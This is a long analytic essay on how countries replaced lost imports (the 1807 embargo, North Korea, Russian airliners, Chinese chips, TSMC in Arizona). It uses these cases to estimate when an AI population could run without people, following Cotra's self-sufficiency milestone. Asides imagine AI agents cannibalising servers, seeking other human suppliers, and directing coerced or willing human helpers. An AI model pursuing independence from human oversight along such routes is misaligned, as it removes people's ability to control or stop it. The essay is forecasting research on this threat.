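The formula uses one value of θ for all imports, so it understates the loss when a few imports have no substitute. In a hypothetical country, a fifth of spending goes on imports, including 1% on fuel for pumps that irrigate fields producing a tenth of national income. If nothing else can run the pumps, losing the fuel alone costs the country up to 10% of its income, more than twice what the formula gives for losing all its imports.

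The formula also leaves out what it takes to build replacements, including new factories, ruined batches and years of waiting. It compares income before and after the cutoff as if workers and machines had already moved to their new jobs.

### Jefferson's embargo, 1807 to 1809

During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy was seizing American ships and sailors. President Thomas Jefferson hoped to change British policy by withholding trade, and Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading in the United States. The ban lasted about 14 months. It was one of the few times a trading economy has come close to autarky in peacetime, and economists can estimate the cost from surviving price records.

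Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home, and their average price fell by 27% in six months. Imported goods eventually cost about a third more. In *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, Irwin (2001) used these changes to calculate how much extra money Americans would have needed in 1808 to live as well as they had in 1807. The first version put the cost at 8% of gross national product (GNP), which Irwin lowered to about 5% in the version published in 2005.

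| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Imports of 1807, at embargo prices | 113.2 |
| Less exports and shipping of 1807, at embargo prices | −66.3 |
| Less customs revenue on goods that still arrived | −7.7 |
| Less an adjustment for unbalanced trade | −1.5 |
| Less the gain from producers switching to scarce goods | −2.3 |
| Less the gain from consumers switching to cheaper goods | −2.3 |
| Loss | 33.1 |

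The loss was 4.9% of GNP, which was about $680 million. The figures for the two gains from switching are partly guesses. Irwin assumed that domestic producers could replace half of the lost manufactured imports. Full replacement would reduce the loss to 4.2%, and no switching would raise it to 5.5%.

Imports were about an eighth of GNP in 1807. With a θ of 5, the trade-loss formula gives a loss of 2.6%. Matching Irwin's estimate would require a θ of about 2.6. A lower θ makes sense over such a short period because buyers and producers had little time to adjust. Some trade also continued, so complete autarky would have caused a larger loss.

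Americans produced little of what they could no longer import. Nearly half of their imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which farmers on the East Coast could not easily produce. An index of industrial output fell by 17% in 1808, entirely because of declines in trades that depended on commerce, such as shipbuilding and flour refining. Output in the industries that competed with imports hardly changed. But the index doesn't cover households that wove their own cloth or blacksmiths, and Philadelphia's workshops did make more carpets, glass and chemicals.

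The United States suffered fairly little because it exported food and could do without most of what it imported. Congress also let American ships that were already abroad bring home what they had bought, and import prices did not start rising sharply until the autumn of 1808. By early 1809 people in New England were talking of secession, and Congress repealed the embargo without having changed British policy. Anyone who expected the repeal had little reason to build a factory that would soon face British competition again.

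### North Korea's hidden dependence

North Korea's official doctrine was *juche*, loosely translated as self-reliance. In practice, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*, the country depended on Soviet oil sold at subsidised "friendship" prices. Its farms, highly mechanised for such a poor country, used oil for tractors and irrigation pumps, and its factories used it to make fertiliser. An official could truthfully call the tractors, the fertiliser and the rice North Korean, even though they all relied on imported oil.

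After 1989 Moscow began charging market prices, which North Korea could not pay. By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia were about a tenth of what it had bought from the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. Pumps stopped, tractors stood idle and fertiliser production fell. China replaced some of the lost supplies at first, then cut its grain shipments in 1994 and wanted cash for the rest.

North Korea published almost no reliable figures, so the best estimates come from outside the country. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in total. Mining and manufacturing fell from roughly two-fifths of the economy to a quarter, which suggests that industrial output more than halved. South Korean estimates put the grain harvest at 4.4 million tons in 1991, 3.9 million in 1993 and 3.5 million in 1995. The country had little spare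 farmland before or after the decline, so lower yields probably explain most of it. *Famine in North Korea* (Noland and Haggard, 2007) estimates that the famine that followed killed as many as a million people, about 5% of the population.

Even for a country that bought a fifth of its goods abroad, the trade-loss formula would have predicted a loss of about 4%. The Soviet subsidies make such a prediction less accurate, because oil bought at half the world price counts for only half as much in a country's import bill, which makes the country look less dependent than it is. AI agents might be in a similar position if human repair work cost them very little but they could not run without it.

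### What caused the famine?

The United States Institute of Peace dates the start of North Korea's food crisis to the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union and China sharply reduced their subsidised food, equipment and oil. Floods in August 1995 made the shortage worse, and the government blamed them for the crisis, but openDemocracy points out that food supplies were falling and death rates rising before the floods.

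Noland and Haggard put more of the blame on the government, arguing that it could have avoided the famine by continuing to import food commercially or by seeking foreign aid much sooner. Cuba's experience partly supports their argument. Cuba lost its Soviet oil at the same time and went through years of hunger, but it kept importing food and had no famine on this scale.

Other writers disagree about the state rationing system, which collapsed during the shortage. Andrew Natsios, an American aid official, treated the collapse as a major cause of starvation. Monthly Review's *Industrial Agriculture* argues instead that the original cause was the country's industrial style of farming, since rationing had delivered basic necessities when it worked well. This is a fair point about why there was too little food, but it doesn't explain who went without, which depended on how the state distributed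 what was left.

Harvests probably fell mostly because North Korea lost Soviet supplies, and the government's choices made the shortfall so deadly. Nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. Noland, Robinson and Wang built a model of the economy to compare possible remedies in another paper called *Famine in North Korea*. They had to estimate the model's underlying accounts from data they described as incomplete and full of gross errors.

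### Russia's airliners before 2022

Russia had eight years' warning before the sanctions of 2022. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, Western countries imposed sanctions, and the Russian government banned many Western foods and launched import substitution programmes across industry. Farmers soon replaced much of the imported pork and poultry. Aircraft makers mostly kept buying foreign parts, which were good and largely still available.

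Russia's aircraft industry faced one early embargo in 2018 and 2019, when American sanctions cut off the composite materials for the wings of the MC-21, a new jet intended to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. The first MC-21 with a wing of Russian composites flew in December 2021, so replacing a single material took about three years.

At the start of 2022, about two-thirds of Russian airlines' passenger aircraft were foreign, and these carried about 95% of passengers. According to Fortune's *War is latest setback for Russia's answer to the Boeing 737 Max* (2022), Russian regulators had just certified a version of the MC-21 with American Pratt & Whitney engines. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and within weeks its airlines lost access to new Western aircraft, spare parts and technical support. This break was much more sudden than the American controls on chip sales to China. Richard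 Aboulafia, an American aviation analyst, predicted that the MC-21 would have to be reinvented and that it would take "a bunch of years".

### A thousand aircraft by 2030

In June 2022 the Russian government approved a plan to build 1,036 domestic aircraft by 2030, including 108 passenger aircraft by the end of 2024. BBC News Russian later found that factories had built seven of the 108, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia revealed to have built just 7 of the 108 passenger planes* (2024). Even these few did not replace imports. The Insider's *Reverse thrust* describes the output of those years as a handful of Superjets, Russia's regional jet, built from stockpiled foreign components, and a few modernised Soviet models.

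Зубов (2026) writes in *Авиапром и рынок* that by November 2026 airlines had received none of the thousand promised aircraft. The government was ending the programme four years early and drafting a "more realistic" schedule to 2035. The table shows the three main models, with test counts from Коммерсантъ's *Sukhoi Superjet-100 завершил почти 80% летных испытаний* (2026).

| Model | First deliveries promised for | Position in late 2026 | Draft target to 2035 |
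|---|---|---|---|
| SJ-100, the Superjet with Russian parts | 2023 | 233 of 294 certification flights done by October | 182 |
| MC-21 with Russian parts | 2024 | 115 of 301 certification flights done by October | 264 |
| Il-114-300, a turboprop | 2024 | First deliveries possible in December | 93 |

The SJ-100 is closer to being ready than the MC-21. Its Russian engine is already certified, and the head of the aviation regulator hopes to certify the aircraft in the first quarter of 2027 (Карпенко, 2026, *Импортозамещенный SJ-100 может быть сертифицирован в I квартале 2027 года*). Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline, expects its first eight MC-21s in the last quarter of 2027 and ten more in 2028 (Илюхин, 2026, *"Аэрофлот" получит первые самолеты МС-21 в конце 2027 года*). The May 2024 version of the plan called for 40 MC-21s by the end of 2026 and 270 by 2030 (www1.ru, 2025, *MC-21 Falls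 Short of Plans*). The new draft calls for about 270 by 2035.

Much of the delay comes from having to replace so many parts at once. The SJ-100 needed about 40 new systems and components, including its avionics, landing gear and fire protection, and engineers had to test them together in flight. Replacements also tend to be heavier. The Insider reported in 2025 that Russian materials and equipment had added nearly six tons to the MC-21 and cut its range to 2,800 kilometres. *The “Boeing Killer” That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, gives the earlier version's range as 5,100 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in belittling Russian aircraft, and The Insider's figures predate most of the flight tests, but senior Russian officials have also discussed a shorter version to suit the aircraft's weight.

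Russia also failed to build many Tu-214s, a Soviet design already in service, so foreign parts do not explain the whole shortfall. The Tu-214's suppliers were busy with military orders, and the factory planned four aircraft for 2025 but looked likely to finish one. Airlines weren't keen on it either. It needs a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and Aeroflot asked for nearly 100 changes to the cabin, then began looking for a way out of its order. In November 2024 the head of Rostec, the state corporation that controls the aircraft makers, said the plan had to fit what airlines intended and could afford to buy (Interfax, 2024, *Russia needs to coordinate aircraft production with airlines' plans and capabilities*). Russian airlines could still fly the Boeings they had. America's wartime rubber programme did not have this problem, because nobody could get natural rubber.

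### Keeping the foreign fleet in the air

Those Boeings and Airbuses have lasted much better than many people expected in 2022. Russia kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. In the summer of 2026, the business daily Kommersant counted 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines as out of service, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). That is 19%, and experts consider about 10% normal. So after more than four years the embargo was keeping perhaps 60 extra aircraft on the ground, not counting any that airlines had already retired.

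Russian airlines with many recent Western jets have had the most difficulty getting engines and support, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). S7, Russia's largest private airline, had 33 of its 104 aircraft out of service, mostly because of engine problems. But Pobeda, a budget airline owned by Aeroflot, was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s.

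Russian airlines have kept flying partly by taking parts from one aircraft to repair another. Litnarovych's *Russia Promotes Boeing Rival While Keeping Fleet Flying by Dismantling Aircraft* cites a Ukrainian intelligence report that describes this practice, and Reuters reported it as early as 2022. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft and cannot buy five kinds of part. In one year six parts of each kind fail, all on different aircraft, so 30 aircraft are each missing one part. If mechanics strip six of the 30, they get enough good parts to repair the other 24, so 94 aircraft can fly instead of 70. If parts keep failing at this rate, the airline still has 73 working aircraft after five years. AI agents that lost access to new chips could do the same with broken servers, so their computing power would shrink slowly rather than disappear at once.

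Russian airlines have also bought Western parts through intermediaries in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Tajikistan. Customs records that Reuters analysed in 2023 showed at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reaching the airlines this way in about a year. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) finds that Russia has had persistent trouble obtaining electronics and machine tools for its air force and airlines, yet has kept both flying.

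Russia's airlines have little spare capacity left. The country's airline association reported in early 2026 that passengers filled 89.5% of seats, which experts called the limit of the system. It also reported that foreign aircraft were retiring faster than Russian ones could replace them (www1.ru, 2026, *Has the Russian aircraft fleet exhausted itself?*). Domestic traffic fell by 1.6% in January and February from a year earlier, as airlines moved aircraft to more profitable international routes. Industry insiders quoted in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) say that Russia has avoided a safety crisis so far but expect the fleet to keep shrinking.

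### Finding another supplier

A country that loses a supplier can often find another one faster than it can build a factory. For many goods, what Russia calls import substitution has largely meant buying from China. Chinese brands' share of Russia's new car market rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than half in 2023. American officials estimated that China also supplied about 70% of Russia's imported machine tools in late 2023.

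This hasn't worked for airliners. China's C919, which competes with the Boeing 737, has Western engines, so China cannot sell it to Russia without risking its own supply of them. In 2023 China also left a joint project with Russia to build a long-haul jet, according to The Insider because even China could not replace the engines and other key parts that were to come from the United States and Europe. By late 2026 Russia had therefore replaced almost none of its Western airliners with new Russian or Chinese ones, and was mainly using up the aircraft it already had.

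In October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam to lease it aircraft complete with crews and maintenance. Any aircraft Vietnam sent would be Airbus or Boeing jets, and the Vietnamese airlines could face sanctions themselves, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). A new supplier is little help if it depends on the one that cut off the buyer. AI agents cut off by one company or country might likewise look for other people to supply them before trying to do without people. They would have the same problem if everyone they approached bought chips from the same few factories.

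## What the cases show about capital, time and capability

In the table below, years are counted from the date beside each case, which is when the programme began or the supplier withdrew. A dash means a figure is missing, and a question mark means it is poorly supported. The table leaves out the American embargo of 1807 and North Korea's loss of Soviet oil because neither country replaced much of what it lost.

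| Case and start | Starting capability | Years to first output | Years to competitive cost or quality | Capital | What stayed foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, tractors, 1928 | Copying the Fordson, partly with American parts | 2 | – | Imported equipment for all industry, at least 4% of investment (?) | Designs, most machine tools |
| Germany, petrol from coal, 1936 | A working process and plants | 0 | Never, on price | RM 1,150 million planned, 7% of 1938 military spending | Much of its oil, most iron ore |
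| Germany, rubber from coal, 1936 | A process still in development | 2 (?) | Never, on price | RM 400 million for one plant | Natural rubber, at least until 1938 |
| United States, rubber, 1940 | Known chemistry, large oil industry | 2 | – | – | The type of rubber, first developed in Germany |
| Brazil and Mexico, manufactures, about 1950 | Most consumer goods | 0 | Cars still dear in the late 1960s | – | Capital goods: over half in Mexico, a tenth in Brazil |
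| South Korea, heavy industry, 1973 | Little heavy industry | – | About 10 (?) | – | Machines, some materials |
| Brazil, small computers, 1977 | Engineers able to copy | – | Not by 1992 | – | Processor chips |
| East Germany, memory chips, 1977 | Up to nine years behind | 11, for a megabit prototype | Never | 20 billion marks of research, 1981–88 (?) | Many chipmaking machines |
| Samsung, memory chips, 1983 | Simple chips | Under 1 | 9 | Hundreds of millions of dollars in the first few years (?) | Most chipmaking machines |
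| China, lithography machines, 2002 | Almost none | 9 for a prototype, 24 for immersion machines | Not by 2026 | – | Lenses and other parts |
| China, chips, 2014 | Older chips | 5, for 14 nm | Yes in older chips, no in AI processors | $150 billion of public money, 0.2% of investment (?) | Most machines, much advanced memory |
| Russia, airliners, 2022 | Aircraft with Western engines and systems | No new model after 4 | Not by 2026 | – | Most of the fleet |

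The capital column is the weakest because only the Soviet Union and China have anything like a share of national investment, and the two shares count different things. The Soviet 4% covers imported machinery for every industry and mixes two kinds of rouble. The Chinese 0.2% covers public but not private money for one industry, as a share of the roughly $75 trillion that the whole country invested from 2014 to 2025. The column still suggests that spending more was not enough. Samsung caught up on a much smaller budget than East Germany's, and Germany's fuel programme ran short of steel and workers as well as capital.

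### Finished goods before machines

The Soviet Union, Mexico, South Korea, Samsung and China all made finished products while still relying on foreign machines to make them.

Governments partly chose this order. In 1956 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, quoted by Irwin, advised poor countries to "give free entrance to capital goods" and restrict imports of consumer goods. Mexico did roughly that, so its machinery imports are weak evidence that it could not have made the machines itself. Brazil promoted machine building and replaced most of its imported capital goods with domestic ones.

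Countries have also sometimes developed their own machines or parts before the goods that depend on them. Chinese firms now supply a larger share of the etching machines that China buys than of the chips it uses. Russia had a domestic composite wing for the MC-21 airliner years before the aircraft was ready to deliver.

Countries seem to depend longest on foreign suppliers for products that only a few firms in the world can make, including chemicals as well as machines. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea in a dispute over wartime history. South Korea bought only about $400 million worth a year, but $80 billion of its chip exports depended on them, according to Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*. Another example is C4F6, a gas for etching flash memory, with world sales of about $250 million. A factory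 that has tuned its process to C4F6 can't switch to another gas. Varas and colleagues estimate that if one of the three main producers stopped for good, flash output could suffer for two or three years.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

Suppose a country is three generations behind the leader and needs two years to master each one. It would catch up in six years if the leader released nothing new. If the leader releases a new generation every three years, catching up takes 18 years, because the leader adds six more generations in that time. If the country also needed three years per generation, it would never catch up.

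Samsung went through five generations of memory chip in nine years, while the industry took about three years for each. Brazil's computer makers and East Germany's chipmakers fell further behind the leaders. China now has about half of the world's capacity for older kinds of chip, CSIS reports, but its AI processors are still well behind Nvidia's. Makers of synthetic rubber had an easier target in this respect, because natural rubber was not getting much better each year.

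Russia's airliners do not fit the pattern. The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 change slowly, and Russian engineers already had a flying MC-21. They still missed their dates, largely because they had to replace so many foreign systems at once. Latin American car firms in the 1960s were not chasing a fast-moving technology either. They struggled mainly because each made too few cars.

### Knowledge bought or already in hand

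All the fast programmes started with existing technology. The Soviet Union bought American tractor plants, Samsung licensed an American chip design, and the United States made a German type of rubber. Germany's fuel programme had a more developed process than its rubber programme and did better.

Access to knowledge did not make a programme fast, though. Toshiba helped East Germany for a time, and former ASML engineers helped China build an EUV prototype but could not supply the mirrors.

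This generalisation is also easy to fit to a case afterwards, because whatever knowledge a successful programme had looks decisive, and any failure can be blamed on missing knowledge. It is fairer to judge each case by what people could have known at the start. Buna is a good case by that standard, since Hitler heard in 1936 that chemists had not settled the process. The MC-21 is a poorer one, because the Russian government expected its engineers to replace the foreign systems within about two years.

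### Buyers with nowhere else to go

Germany and the United States accepted expensive synthetic rubber because of war, East Germany's allies had few other places to buy chips, and Huawei can no longer use TSMC. China's government is expanding the captive market for domestic chips. According to CSIS, it reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

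Captive buyers may still find alternatives. Many Brazilians bought smuggled computers, and Russian airlines kept flying their Boeings instead of taking Tu-214s. Americans, who faced no immediate threat of invasion, did not put up with Jefferson's embargo for long.

A captive market keeps a weak producer in business but does not necessarily make it better. South Korea's export targets forced its firms to satisfy buyers who could choose other suppliers, which Brazil's computer makers did not have to do until 1990.

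### The cost of a fully self-sufficient chip industry

None of these programmes replaced every layer of a modern chip industry at once, so the cost of doing that can only be estimated. The best-known estimate comes from Varas and colleagues, who worked for the consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. They imagined every major region making all the chips it used, along with the design software, materials and machines.

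| Layer | Upfront investment, $ billion | Extra cost each year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, with its software and licensed circuits | 40–125 | 13–45 |
| Chipmaking machines | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Fabrication and packaging | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| Total, all regions | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

The totals cover only the chips each region used in 2019. The ranges mainly reflect whether one local firm or three would do each job. Varas and colleagues included 5 to 15 years of research before new designers and toolmakers sold anything, but left out the cost of failed ventures. They also assumed firms would keep their present cost structure while serving much smaller markets.

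If customers covered all the costs, chip prices would rise by 35 to 65%. The extra yearly costs equal only 11 to 30% of the $412 billion of chips sold in 2019, so the rest of the increase must repay the upfront investment, which works out to a repayment period of roughly nine years.

Cost is a poor measure of how hard something is to replace. Machines account for only 10 to 22% of the upfront cost, although they include the lithography equipment that has held China back most. Factories cost far more, but a country with money and willing suppliers can order one.

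The Semiconductor Industry Association had an interest in a high estimate of what self-sufficiency would cost. Varas and colleagues argue against self-sufficiency and broad export controls, and they call for $20–50 billion in American incentives to build factories at home. That request looks modest beside the $400 billion or more in incentives that they say complete self-sufficiency in manufacturing would require. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) also used the self-sufficiency scenario in a submission on supply-chain policy, and Congress passed the CHIPS Act the following year.

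Even so, the estimate of $175–250 billion for China's upfront costs may be too low. China's public spending since 2014 had reached an estimated $150 billion, plus private money, when chips made in China met about 30% of demand. The comparison is rough because some of that spending came before 2019, demand has grown, and subsidies are not the same as investment in plant. But China would probably have to spend far more than the remaining $25–100 billion to meet all of its demand.

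The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the 2021 figures, but investment plans since then suggest higher costs. TSMC now intends to invest $265 billion in Arizona, up from $12 billion in 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the plan includes 12 plants for making and packaging advanced chips. In 2021 Varas and colleagues estimated that $350–420 billion would make the United States self-sufficient in every kind of chip. TSMC's plan for advanced chips alone now amounts to 63–76% of that estimate, and it depends on imported machines.

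### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plants show how quickly know-how can move when its owner helps. The company had its own engineers, a finished process and access to the best machines, so nobody had to reverse-engineer the process from a stolen part.

TSMC still had trouble finding people. In July 2023 it announced that production would probably slip from late 2024 to 2025, and its chairman, Mark Liu, said it might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023). The delay was shorter than expected, and the first plant entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four years after TSMC set up its Arizona subsidiary, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The second plant slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 (Fortune, 2024). TSMC now expects it to start in the second half of 2027, after American customers pressed for more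 chips.

C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that the company's first Arizona plant took at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, and he blamed permits (South China Morning Post's *TSMC’s US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan* (2025)). TechSpot reports that Exyte, which builds chip factories, typically takes 38 months in the United States and about 20 in Taiwan. Construction costs twice as much in the United States, but machines cost about the same. If construction made up a quarter of a plant's cost, doubling it would raise the total by 25%.

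Local supplies were a problem too. Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan* reports that chemicals cost five times as much in Arizona, so TSMC shipped sulphuric acid there from Taiwan via Los Angeles. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes an outage at an outside company's gas plant that sent impure gas into the Arizona factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan.

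The Arizona plant succeeded on chip quality, with early yields about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for over two years, and that Arizona began with dies of about 100 square millimetres, while a Taiwanese plant was making Nvidia dies of almost 800. If we assume, for illustration, 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives 90% for the small die and 45% for the large one. The yields therefore show that TSMC could reproduce a mature process abroad, which is easier than developing a new one there.

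Profitability is harder to judge. In 2025 the Arizona subsidiary's operating income was 8% of its revenue, against 50.8% for the whole company. New plants carry heavy depreciation, and a subsidiary's revenue depends partly on the prices its parent pays. TSMC reports that operating income at its older plant in Nanjing, China, was 38% of revenue, so producing outside Taiwan does not by itself ruin margins. But TSMC founded WaferTech in Washington State in 1996 and needed four years to get the plant running normally. Even then, its profit margin was 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan on the same products.

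Taiwan's plants also remain ahead of Arizona's. Taiwan began high-volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, while TSMC plans to make them at its third Arizona plant by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Early construction of TSMC's first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only began in 2026, and most of its raw-material suppliers had no plant in the state in late 2025. The United States has gained factories, but TSMC still owns the process and the country has not learned to run them without it.

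Varas and colleagues estimated that building replacements elsewhere for all of Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC took about four years to get one Arizona plant into volume production. An emergency might speed up permits, but a disaster that closed Taiwan's factories could also cut off the engineers who made the Arizona transfer work.

### How much twelve cases can support

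The twelve cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. American rubber used German chemistry, Samsung grew up in an economy that the heavy-industry drive had helped to build, and both Chinese programmes were under the same government. Even if a rule held in all of twelve independent cases, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Only the generalisation about knowledge has no clear exception among the fast programmes, and it is also the easiest to fit to the cases after the fact.

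The choice of cases probably also distorts the picture. Stalingrad, Samsung and the East German megabit chip are famous because they were dramatic. Historians have much less to write about a country that quietly began making its own paint or bicycles in the 1950s, or a programme that ministers dropped after a year.

Many governments also had goals other than self-sufficiency. Soviet leaders wanted an industry that could arm the country, Prebisch wanted growth, and South Korea's planners wanted exports as well as weapons. Samsung was trying to sell memory chips at a profit, so its reliance on foreign machines was not a failure by the company's own standards.

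It is hard to separate the effects of bad policy from the real difficulty of replacing foreign suppliers, because Soviet collectivisation, East German planning and Brazil's protected component makers all made replacement more expensive than it had to be. Comparing countries that made the same product helps a little. In memory chips, Samsung needed nine years to catch up, and neither East Germany nor China's CXMT had caught up after ten. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that catching up in memory takes about a decade even under fairly favourable conditions.

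The years in the table also depend on the starting date. Germany's zero for synthetic petrol leaves out decades of earlier research.

As the last column of the table shows, none of these countries became independent at every layer of what it was trying to replace. So there is no measured time for complete independence, and any estimate for AI agents has to be an extrapolation.

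## What an AI population would have to supply for itself

Every country in these cases had its own people to run whatever it built or bought. AI agents that wanted complete independence would have to replace the people as well. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots behind it, as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died.

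Cotra proposed this milestone as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and one commentator argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, already met that definition. Cotra disagreed, but she finds the term too vague to be worth arguing about at length. Two people can agree on a date for AGI while imagining very different worlds. Her milestone, that the machines would keep running and multiplying after everyone had died, is much harder to misunderstand.

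Cotra's milestone depends on what AI systems are doing as well as what they could do. If an AI system could run a power station but people still ran it, the population would not be self-sufficient. She counts this as an advantage. She doubts that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years once AI systems could do the work. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future rather than about a definition.

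However, nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period when AI systems and robots do most of the work, people still help here and there, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. The AI systems might not know either. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI could be confident of rebuilding its supply chain only if it had practised every part. People would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

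### From the power station to the quartz mine

An AI population needs electricity before anything else. Batteries and diesel generators can run a data centre through a short power cut, but after that it depends on a grid whose power stations, lines and transformers need constant repair. The data centre also needs working pumps and fans and a sound roof. Its processors wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts.

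An AI population would need a chip factory to replace its processors. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the cost of a leading factory at $10–25 billion and the building time at two to four years. Hundreds or thousands of specialised machines in the factory carry out thousands of steps on each wafer. Few such factories exist to take over, since TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

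The factories in turn need mines, refineries and chemical works, and ships and trucks to connect them. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online map published in 2026, traces some of the less obvious supply routes. High-purity quartz for silicon wafers comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Steel mills in Ukraine supplied neon for chipmaking lasers. An insulating film in Nvidia's processors starts out as Brazilian sugarcane. The map has 109 stages in 15 countries, with 213 links between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

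Robots would have to do the physical work at all these stages, which adds their own motors, gears, batteries and sensors to the list. Some of the robots would spend their time repairing the others.

Cotra's word "indefinitely" adds further requirements. A population that kept growing would use up its best mines and have to find substitutes, cope with its own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science and technology far beyond what people have now. Keeping a fixed number of AI systems running for fifty years would be much easier, and enough for some purposes.

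### How many people an AI population still needs

Globaia's map covers materials, companies and places but not workers. Cotra and Lee had no count of workers in their exchange, and Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is a guess. She would like someone to chart the whole chain, including which tasks people do and which machines do, and then track the number of people as it falls.

The number of people an AI population needs falls slowly at first, even when automation goes well. Suppose the population needs 20 million people today and stays the same size.

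| Share of the work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 99.995% | 1,000 |

Cotra's concern about a few coerced or willing helpers begins near the bottom of this table, when nearly all the work is already automatic.

She also asks whether the remaining people would need expertise. Her example is a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing whatever an AI system tells them, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks AI could direct a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, because the jobs left for them are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile has one task its robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine.

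The remaining people's power depends partly on their expertise. If only a few hundred engineers can keep a chip factory running, they are very hard to replace when they refuse to work. When someone who carries boxes on instruction refuses, the AI system needs only to find another person who will carry them.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how much output would fall if people disappeared. Farm output would still fall by 100%, because a combine harvester does nothing without a farmer. AI reaches what she calls "adequacy" once some output would continue without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy" output would rise if the people left.

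AI is self-sufficient, roughly, when it is adequate at everything involved in producing and running AI. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to come earlier, and would not be very surprised if it had already arrived. So AI systems might be able to improve their own software without human help while still relying on people to keep the power on.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about how know-how spreads, which the next chapter covers. Most of the remaining difference comes from their views on robots.

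Lee doubts that today's robot hands are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that the robots' control software is the bigger problem, as it was with self-driving cars. Denain and Rivière (2026) partly support her in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, noting that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Hands therefore seem to be the least important part of the disagreement.

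His second objection is durability. He contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days with a human body that works for decades. No company would buy millions of robots like that, but an AI population with no other source of labour might accept them, as Germany accepted expensive rubber. If a robot breaks down after every 168 hours of work, and another robot takes ten hours to mend it, repairs use up about 6% of the robots' working time. The population could sustain that if robots can do the repairs and have the parts.

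Lee and Cotra disagree most about the last few percent of tasks. Lee expects companies to keep buying simple machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts over or fix a jam, because that is cheaper than a humanoid. He points out that the driverless-taxi company Waymo could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Cotra expects one general system to learn the odd physical jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time after training on a very broad mix of text. If she is right, the bottom rows of the table could follow soon after the top ones, but they could take decades if each leftover task needs its own solution.

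Cotra also sees a route that needs few robots like today's. Very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that this would need a different kind of technology, which would take decades to develop. Figures on robots don't help us judge this route.

### Robots at the end of 2026

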